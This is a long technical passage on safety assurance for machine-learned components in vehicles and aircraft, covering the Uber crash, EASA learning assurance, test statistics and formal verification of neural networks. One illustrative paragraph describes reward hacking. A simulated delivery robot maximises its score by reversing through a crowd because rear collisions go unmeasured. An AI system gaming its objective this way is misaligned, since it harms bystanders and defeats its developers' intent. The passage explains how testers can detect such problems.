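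Uber had the information it needed to anticipate this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters but had not designed the software for them.

The missing requirement was only part of the cause. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

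Uber later changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to remember an object's earlier positions. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on an accident it already understood. The result suggests that its engineers could meet the requirement once they had recognised it, but it does not show that they had found every other omission.

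### Analysing people and machines as a team

Uber's design also gave the operator the job of watching an automated system for failures. The NTSB cites consistent research findings that humans are very poor at this and become less attentive as the system becomes more reliable. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for such problems during design.

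Analysts start with a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do. They mark every point where one passes something to the other, then apply a standard list of possible failures, adapted to the system. For example, an operator might not use the machine's output as its designer intended, or a small change in the machine's input might greatly change its output. Analysts then trace each failure to its causes and effects.

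The paper's example is an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. Suppose an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land, and the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the assistant or accept its recommendations without understanding them. One possible cause is that small changes in the data keep changing the recommended sequence. Designers could make the recommendations easier to understand, train controllers, or watch for unusual patterns in which recommendations controllers accept.

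In Uber's case, asking about the designer's intentions would have pointed to the risk of an operator who stops watching the road. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and Larwood and colleagues do not test their method on a real system or compare it with others. Their checklist is reasonable, but nobody has measured its benefits yet.

### Environments that nobody can fully specify

No list of requirements will ever describe an open street completely. Uber could have allowed for jaywalkers and still overlooked something else. STPA helps analysts only with losses and hazards they can recognise, and a formal tool checks only the variables that someone has defined. Larwood and colleagues describe the validation of operating domains as an open research question.

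Engineers usually handle the gap between the specification and the world by restricting the domain, writing down the assumptions behind the restriction, and checking them while the system runs. This shows them where part of the gap is, but does not close it. Under ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, developers also search for unknown dangerous situations, add any they find to the known ones, and estimate how likely the remaining unknown ones are.

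Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A car can check SMIRK's speed limit with a speedometer and its daylight condition with a light sensor. SMIRK also assumes that pedestrians are upright, which is harder to check because a detector that cannot recognise a person lying in the road gives no sign that it missed one.

SMIRK has a second learned model that compares images with the training data and rejects unfamiliar ones. This prevents ghost braking, but it also means the car will not brake for a real pedestrian who looks unfamiliar. That may be acceptable when a driver is watching the road, but would be much harder to justify in a driverless car. The restricted domain also makes the system less useful, since few roads have no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

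Uber's tests in Tempe had a restricted domain too. The software could not start driving outside mapped routes, and operators were responsible for keeping to the weather limits. Neither the software nor the operators had to check whether people crossed only at crosswalks. If Uber had listed as an assumption that people cross only at crosswalks, and asked operators to report exceptions, the first report of a jaywalker would have disproved it.

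## Checking the data and the training process

An assumption such as "people cross only at crosswalks" can also enter a system through its training data. If every pedestrian in the training pictures is on a crosswalk, a detector may learn to rely on the white stripes, even though nobody wrote that assumption down. Engineers therefore need to review a learned component's training data as closely as they review written requirements.

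### How data replaces detailed requirements

A learned component still has written high-level requirements, such as a limit on how many pedestrians it may miss. Labelled examples replace the lower-level requirements that would explain how to recognise a pedestrian. A wrong label therefore has much the same effect as a wrong requirement, and a condition missing from the data resembles a missing requirement.

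SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, are drafting a machine-learning standard. Their presentation on it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies the missing trace from requirements to design as a gap in current certification. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed addressing this gap by shifting assurance towards the data, the learning and the verification of that learning (Aviation Today, 2021).

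EASA calls this learning assurance. Its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, covers all planned and systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements, cope with disturbances and generalise, which means performing well on new inputs.

The comparison between data and requirements fails when it comes to generalisation. A requirement to find runways in snow applies to every snowy runway, but a network can learn to handle all 500 snowy runway pictures in a dataset and still miss a snowy runway it hasn't seen before.

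### The W-shaped process

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) describes the W-shaped process for systems that assist people or work with them. For example, a developer building a network to find the runway in camera images and show a pilot where it is would go through five main stages, often returning to earlier ones.

| Stage | What the developer does | Evidence produced |
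|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | Defines the conditions the network must handle and the quality of data it needs | Reviewed ranges for brightness, blur and distance, traced to the aircraft's operating domain |
| Data collection and checking | Gathers, labels, cleans and divides the data | Records of every source and change, results of label and coverage checks, separate training, validation and test sets |
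| Training | Chooses a network and a measure of error, then adjusts the weights | Training curves, validation scores, evidence that repeated training gives a similar network |
| Verification of the trained model | Tests the network on data that played no part in training | Test scores, results with noise and in bad weather, a fixed description of the network |
| Verification on the target hardware | Converts the network for the aircraft's computer and tests it again | A comparison of the two versions, results with the real sensors and interfaces |

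In the first stage, the developer translates the aircraft's operating domain into image terms, as with the delivery robot's camera. Specialists review the resulting ranges and how they depend on one another. If the network performs well enough only in part of the domain, its ranges may be narrower than the aircraft's, but the rest of the system then has to handle the conditions outside them.

Cleaning can damage data as well as improve it. A developer might delete an unusually dark picture as a camera fault when it shows a real approach at dusk. EASA lists removing supposed outliers as a source of error, along with faulty labels and using different cameras in development and in service. Developers must be able to trace each dataset back to its sources and reproduce every change.

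Before training, developers have to choose the loss function, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce, and describe how it relates to the performance the aircraft needs. They keep the test set for the next stage.

Verification of the trained model includes two kinds of stability. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data produce a similar network. A trained network *f* is stable if a small change in an image *x* causes only a small change in the output:

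‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ implies ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε

Developers also test the network in snow or fog, on images from outside its domain, and on adversarial inputs chosen to make it fail. If it performs poorly, they may return to the data. If they then add training images similar to the ones the network got wrong, the old test set no longer gives a fair result, and EASA warns that they may need a new one.

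The last stage is needed because conversion can change the network's answers. Suppose the network reports a runway only when the score is above 0.5. A runway that scores 0.501 on the training computer might score 0.498 on the aircraft's computer, which stores numbers less precisely, and the network would miss the runway. Developers therefore set a tolerance for such differences, repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer, and confirm that the test data covered the whole domain.

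Many developers start with a network that someone else has trained. They may use the supplier's documents as evidence for the training stage, but if those documents are inadequate, the developers have to meet the training objectives themselves, which could be difficult without the original data.

### Completeness, representativeness and independence

A test set is complete if it contains enough examples of every condition in the operating domain. It is representative if its important characteristics are distributed much as they will be in service. For safety-related systems, EASA treats a test set as independent if it shares no data point with the training and validation sets.

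Developers can check completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. With five ranges of distance and four levels of light, the runway detector has 20 boxes, and any empty box is a gap in the data. Developers can also plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for clusters and empty areas. EASA accepts that such checks usually need extensive expert judgement, because reliable information about how often each condition occurs is hard to get.

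Standard statistical tests can check whether the data is representative by comparing its brightness or time of day with what the aircraft will encounter. Images also vary in ways that nobody can list, such as the landscape behind a runway, so EASA describes a second program that estimates whether a dataset comes from the intended conditions. Developers check this program on images from inside and outside those conditions, and they do not need to label what the images show.

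Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in 1,000 is at dusk in heavy rain, a representative set would need 3 million approaches to include 3,000 such approaches. Developers can collect the rare cases separately, but they then have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs before they calculate overall accuracy.

Ensuring that the training and test sets share no data point is a weak safeguard for video. Two consecutive images are different data points but show almost the same scene, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set makes the test too easy. It is safer to keep each recording, and perhaps each airport, entirely in one set.

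### How many test images are enough

EASA asks developers to give a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error in development and its error in service. Theory offers such limits. One formula uses the number of training examples *N* and the VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of examples that networks of a given design could label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

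√[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

With a million training images, a VC dimension of 10,000 and δ of 0.05, the limit is about 23 percentage points. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take more than 170 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large networks. Developers can use a large test set to get a tighter limit that does not depend on the network's complexity.

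Suppose the runway detector must be 99.9 per cent accurate. By the formula for a test without failures, showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires about 3,000 independent images with no errors. Overall accuracy could still hide poor accuracy in one condition, as it did for people with umbrellas. If the detector must reach 99.9 per cent in each of its 20 conditions separately, the test needs about 3,000 images for each, or about 60,000 in total.

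Overall confidence stays at 95 per cent, because a detector that falls short in even one condition has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20 tests. This would no longer hold if the developer could drop the failed conditions from the domain and keep the others, because a detector slightly too weak in all 20 conditions would still pass one test on average.

Good detectors will often fail such a strict test. A detector with 99.99 per cent accuracy has a tenth of the permitted error rate, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of completing all 60,000 images without an error. Allowing one error per condition raises its chance of passing to 18 per cent but requires about 95,000 images. A developer who uses up a test set needs a similar number of new images to replace it.

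The images must also be independent. A camera recording ten images per second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but they all show one approach. Suppose instead that the 3,000 images come from 100 clips of 30 images each, and the correlation between results within a clip is 0.5. A standard correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 194 independent images. With no errors, these would support a claim of roughly 98.5 per cent accuracy.

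Testing every combination of conditions separately would take far more images. Ten features with four values each have about a million combinations, so 3,000 images of each would come to about 3 billion. EASA asks developers to cover all *pairs* of domain parameters when they evaluate performance. Each pair of features has 16 combinations of values, so 48,000 well-balanced images would provide 3,000 examples of each combination. This is much more practical, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as dusk, rain and a dirty lens.

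### Averages and training objectives

The Department of Defense guidebook's warnings about average performance and reward hacking both concern the training objective, so testers can look for these problems as soon as a first version exists.

Training usually reduces the average error over all examples. If a fraction *w* of the examples shows a rare condition, the average is

(1 − *w*) × (error in common conditions) + *w* × (error in the rare condition)

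In the delivery robot's test set, 3 per cent of people carried umbrellas. If the training data had the same proportion, an improvement of one percentage point for everyone else would outweigh a deterioration of up to 32 points for people with umbrellas.

The loss function can determine whether rare errors matter. Suppose two networks estimate an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centre line on 1,000 approaches. Network A is always wrong by 1 metre. Network B is wrong by 0.9 metres on 999 approaches and by 60 metres on the last one.

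| | Mean error | Mean squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.00 m | 1.00 m² | 1 m |
| Network B | 0.96 m | 4.41 m² | 60 m |

Network B has the lower mean error, but its worst error could put the aircraft off the runway. Network A has the lower squared error because squaring gives large errors much more weight. Neither measure would reveal the 60-metre error if the data did not include that approach. Testers can ask for every new version's largest errors and its results in each condition, and reject a version that gets worse in a critical condition even if its average improves.

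Reward hacking is most familiar from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a sequence of choices and no single choice has a known correct answer, so developers score the results. Suppose they train the delivery robot in a simulator. It gains 10 points for a delivery, and loses 1 point per minute and 100 points for each collision that its front bumper detects. A careful trip takes nine minutes and scores 1 point. If the robot reverses through a crowd, hitting people with its unmonitored rear, it arrives in four minutes and scores 6. Training will favour reversing, because the score omits rear collisions, which the developers also wanted to prevent.

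To find this early, testers need a measurement that did not contribute to the score, such as the simulator's record of every contact. They should look first at the trips with the highest scores, since an exploit would appear there.

A similar problem can occur when training uses labelled examples. If every runway in the data has its lights on, the detector can score well by finding lights. Testing it on pictures of unlit runways and brightly lit roads would reveal this, but a test set from the same airports would not.

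### Synthetic data

When developers cannot photograph enough rare or dangerous conditions, EASA allows them to fill the gaps by altering real pictures or by generating synthetic ones, for example with a simulator. Altered copies add less than the same number of new pictures would, because 3,000 rotated versions of 100 pictures still show only 100 approaches.

Synthetic images need validation because they may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's output. Suppose a simulator draws every raindrop as a straight vertical streak. If the developer uses it for both training and testing, the detector may learn to ignore vertical streaks and pass the test, then fail when real drops blur the lens. Using different images for the test doesn't expose the problem, because the simulator makes the same mistake in both sets. A perfect score on 3,000 such images would support 99.9 per cent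 accuracy only in the simulator's rain.

One check is to photograph several hundred real scenes, recreate them in the simulator, and compare the detector's results scene by scene. Similar error totals are not enough, because if the detector misses ten runways in each set but not the same ten, the simulator is not reproducing the causes of the real errors.

EASA prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of normal flight. The exception is surrogate models, which are fast approximations of more detailed models. Their test data may come entirely from the detailed model, because its output is what they must reproduce. The detailed model must then be compared with the real world separately.

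### The status of the European rules and the joint standard

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for individual parts of aviation.

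The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or released the second proposal. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present.

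The joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, has not been issued either. EUROCAE's web page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting information due in June 2027. The target has already moved at least twice. An earlier version of the page gave the end of 2025, and by August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 while working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot.

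The first issue will cover only supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, where reward hacking is most familiar, in a second issue.

### Whether a good process produces good behaviour

A developer can complete every stage of the W and still produce an unsafe component. Suppose the specialists who define the runway detector's domain forget that snow can cover the runway markings. Later checks will compare the data with a domain that omits snow-covered markings. The records will be in order and the test score will be correct for that domain, but the detector may fail when snow covers the markings.

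Werner points out that EASA's framework sets objectives but does not specify the tools or processes for meeting them. Two developers could therefore both report that specialists had reviewed their data for completeness, even if one review took an afternoon and the other took months.

However, much of the evidence from the W comes from measuring the network's behaviour through test scores, trials with noise and runs on the aircraft's own computer. Interpreting these results requires knowing the process behind them. A perfect score on 3,000 images supports 99.9 per cent accuracy only if the images came from the right conditions and the network had not seen them before. Both points can be checked from records of where the images came from and how developers used them, but not from the score itself.

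Even if the test is valid, its 60,000 images support only a claim of at most one error in 1,000, which is far too many for equipment whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Aviation grades equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at level A or B, because operating experience is limited and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. The draft joint standard also goes no higher than level C.

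These limits suggest that regulators share some of the doubt about relying on process. They also affect what EASA expects when a developer cannot fully meet the learning assurance objectives. The design should first minimise the remaining risk and then mitigate what is left.

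## Proving properties of networks and control loops at design time

A network that classifies 60,000 test images correctly may still misclassify the next one. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Engineers can attempt such a proof as soon as they have a trained network, long before they have a vehicle to put it in.

For a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of allowed outputs, the claim to prove is:

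for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

A verification tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. If the tool shows that none exists, the claim is proved. If it finds one, the claim is false and the engineers have a specific input to study. The tool may also run out of time, leaving the claim neither proved nor disproved.

### A small proof by hand

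Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.

The simplest approach is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the other term, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement, because the calculation allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which would require *x*₁ to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂.

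Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first term is zero and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Bound propagation calculates the ranges of a network's values layer by layer. Branch-and-bound also splits the problem into cases. The tool drops any case that the bounds already prove and splits the remaining ones again, until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

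Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Let *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*z*) is at most (−*z* + 1)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels *z* and leaves exactly 1, which proves the requirement without splitting. Linear bounds keep the information that both terms depend on *z*, which plain ranges lose. The strongest current tools pass linear bounds through the whole network, adjust their slopes, and split only where the result is still too loose.

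Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, the running time depends on how many cases the bounds can eliminate.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

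The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu became the standard test for these methods. It advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

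Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles describing its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It produces a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any value in a continuous range, so it could give bad advice for inputs between the simulated points.

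Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for this problem, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. During its search, it lets a ReLU's output differ from what its input requires, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after five repairs. In a test on eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

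The realistic properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
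| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases for each network.

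### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. These included the question about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to answer.

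One of the three, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 questions. These appear to ask whether each network satisfies the first property in the table above. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on each one it could prove. Faster hardware, including graphics processors, probably explains part of the improvement.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound. It answered 94 per cent of the 3,373 questions in the main track, but its results varied widely between types of network:

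| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

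Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), but failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs, how tightly a tool can bound the network's operations, and which questions are selected. The people who proposed the transformer questions had removed the easy ones. The traffic sign results are the most discouraging for carmakers. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, which each required the network's answer to stay the same when the pixels of a photograph changed within a set limit.

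Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It answered 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and made no errors.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, which matters if their results are to serve as safety evidence. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. The organisers gave it full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. However, most questions with known counterexamples had been filtered out, and the people who proposed the remaining questions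 warn that these may not expose a faulty tool. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Following the control loop

Proving that an ACAS Xu network advises "strong right" does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises next. Closed-loop reachability accounts for both by tracking every state the vehicle could be in as the controller and the vehicle interact.

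A common method divides a vehicle's possible states into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the range of commands the controller could give. Analysts then use the equations of motion to find the states the vehicle could reach one step later, mark every cell that overlaps this region, and repeat the process from the marked cells. If they never mark an unsafe cell, the system is safe from all the starting states. If they do mark one, the vehicle may really be able to reach an unsafe state, or the result may be a false alarm caused by rounding each region up to whole cells.

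TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along the ground, is a good example. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, and a neural network uses them to estimate the aircraft's distance *p* from the centreline and its heading error θ. A hand-written rule turns these estimates into a steering angle φ. In a simple model, the state after a time step Δ*t* is

*p*′ = *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin θ

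θ′ = θ + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan φ

where *v* is the speed, 5 metres per second, and *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres.

Suppose one cell covers positions from 4.0 to 4.2 metres left of the centreline and headings from 0 to 0.5 degrees to the left. A verification tool finds that, anywhere in this cell, the controller steers between 2.5 and 3.7 degrees to the right. After a one-second step, the aircraft is between 4.0 and 4.24 metres left of the centreline and points between 2.0 and 3.7 degrees to the right, so it has begun to turn back towards the centreline.

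### Proofs that depend on images

Finding the range of steering angles is the difficult part because the network receives a picture, not the aircraft's position, so the proof needs a set of possible pictures for every position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) describes the lack of a mathematical model connecting an aircraft's state to its camera images as a central challenge for such systems. Even for an image of 8 × 16 pixels, someone would have to define every combination of 128 brightness values that looks like a runway.

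Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got around this by training a second network to generate the images. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They fed its output into a small taxiing network. The combined network has only four inputs, so existing tools can analyse it.

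The analysis divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells and proved two results. First, the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres either side of the centreline, if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. Second, if the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some states in which the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn.

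These guarantees cover only pictures that the generator can draw. The team trained it on 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day for later work. They measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training picture, and even the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of the runway's edge line. This check was worthwhile because another generator they trained seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it could have been mathematically correct but left out much of the runway.

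The property they proved, that the aircraft stays on a runway 20 metres wide, is also much easier to satisfy than what Boeing wanted. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which searched for failures in simulation, Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Some inconclusive results come from the method itself. In the example above, the heading range is calculated by pairing the leftmost heading with the gentlest right turn, although the controller tends to turn harder when the aircraft points further left. This is the same mistake as letting both ReLUs equal 1. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced this error by analysing the equations of motion together with the networks, and by joining several time steps into one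 long network so they rounded up to whole cells less often. The older method's final region for the taxiing aircraft was 175 per cent larger than theirs.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) simplifies the problem differently, by grouping TaxiNet's estimates into discrete positions. The main challenge is still to model the camera and the network.

In the newest work, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied these ideas to emergency braking. They analysed a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and checked almost 12 seconds of driving, with 20 braking commands per second.

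| Camera images | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | No answer | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are due to the car's braking limit rather than the controller. The simulated car can slow by at most about 7.9 metres per second squared. About 35 per cent of the cells were unsafe, and by the braking formula *v*²/2*a*, even full braking from the start could not prevent a collision in about 32 per cent of the states. Nearly all the cells without an answer in the colour version are ones the team had not yet analysed.

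For the colour version, they also built a more informative generator whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of those conditions. The extra inputs of the older generators had no clear physical meaning, so nobody could tell which conditions a proof covered. The pictures still come from a driving simulator, and the team acknowledges that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

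### What engineers do with a counterexample

A counterexample can show that the network needs more training. Reluplex found one for the last property in the ACAS Xu table, where the network's advice differed from the original lookup table's. Simulations had already given some evidence of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

In other cases, trying to verify a requirement exposes a validation problem, because the requirement itself is wrong. "Clear of conflict" was the worst-scoring advisory for some distant intruders in 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and may keep advising a turn for a while.

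Engineers have to repeat every proof after retraining, because training on one counterexample may create an error elsewhere. This is much easier than repeating the delivery robot's 2,900 test trips. All 186 ACAS Xu questions take less than six hours, even if each one uses its full time limit.

Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which a system is used. The taxiing analysis could not guarantee safety when the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards, so a designer could allow the system to take control only when the aircraft is in one of the proved cells. This restriction would then be part of the definition of the operating domain.

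Engineers who want a proof may choose a different network, and the easiest network to verify may not be the best one. Akinwande and colleagues compared distance estimators for the braking system. With about ten GPU-hours for each network, they could verify 120 cells with a small convolutional network, but only ten with a larger network that used attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger network's average error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the small one. A team choosing between them has to weigh everyday accuracy against stronger evidence, and it is better to do this before building the rest of the system around one of them.

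### Robustness and safety

Nobody can write a formal specification of a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove local robustness for perception networks instead. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within a set distance of it.

For images, the measure of closeness is usually the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 1/255 allows each pixel to change by at most one brightness level out of 256.

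This property is precisely defined, but it does not guarantee safety. A detector that reports "no person" for every picture is perfectly robust. A good detector could be robust around each of the 9,920 pedestrians it found in the delivery robot's test and still miss the next person with an umbrella, because opening an umbrella changes many pixels by much more than one level. A lack of robustness can also be harmless. ACAS Xu must switch from advising a weak turn to advising a strong one at some point, and near that point a tiny change in distance will change the advice.

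Making a network provably robust also tends to lower its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. With a limit of two brightness levels, one network classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and a tool could prove robustness for 66 per cent. With a limit of eight levels, which is still a small change compared with rain on a lens, a network of the same design classified 57 per cent correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35 per cent.

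### From the model to the machine

A proof about a control loop relies on simplified equations. Akinwande and colleagues' versions of the taxiing and braking problems include no random disturbances, and the taxiing aircraft moves at a constant speed. A gust of wind or a slippery surface could take the real vehicle outside the states the proof covers. Analysts can add a range of disturbances to the equations, but this enlarges the reachable set and makes the proof harder.

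Another option is to check the assumptions while the vehicle is running. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how HRL Laboratories combined computer-checked proofs with a monitor that measured how far a military vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model.

A less obvious problem is that proofs often treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. If converting the runway detector to run on the aircraft's computer can lower its score by up to 0.003, engineers would need to prove that the score before conversion stays above 0.503, not just above the threshold of 0.5. They would also need to show separately that the conversion never changes the score by more than 0.003.

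Verification tools also round numbers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked that the errors stayed small, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers found that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system and invalid on another.

Some newer autonomous systems include large models that interpret both images and language, which makes proving their properties harder. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that applying formal verification directly to such models faces severe problems of scale and specification. They add that a proved property of a model is useful in practice only if engineers can connect it to what the whole system must do. They recommend designing the system so that the large model passes its results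 to simpler parts in an explicit form, such as a list of objects with positions and uncertainties. Engineers can then focus their proofs on those simpler parts, whose correct behaviour they can specify.

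## Searching for failures in simulation before the system is built

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small network in a simplified control loop. Such proofs are usually infeasible for a complete driving system with several sensors, planning software and unpredictable traffic around it, but engineers can still simulate it and look for cases in which it fails. A simulated crash can expose a fault while the design is still easy to change. With suitable statistical methods, engineers can also use simulations to estimate how often failures occur.

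### What engineers can simulate at each stage

Simulation can begin before anyone has written the software. For an emergency braking system, a first model might represent the pedestrian detector only by its range, say 50 metres, and calculate the car's motion from the braking formula. This would show that the range is too short at 70 km/h on a slippery road, where the car needs 57 metres to stop.

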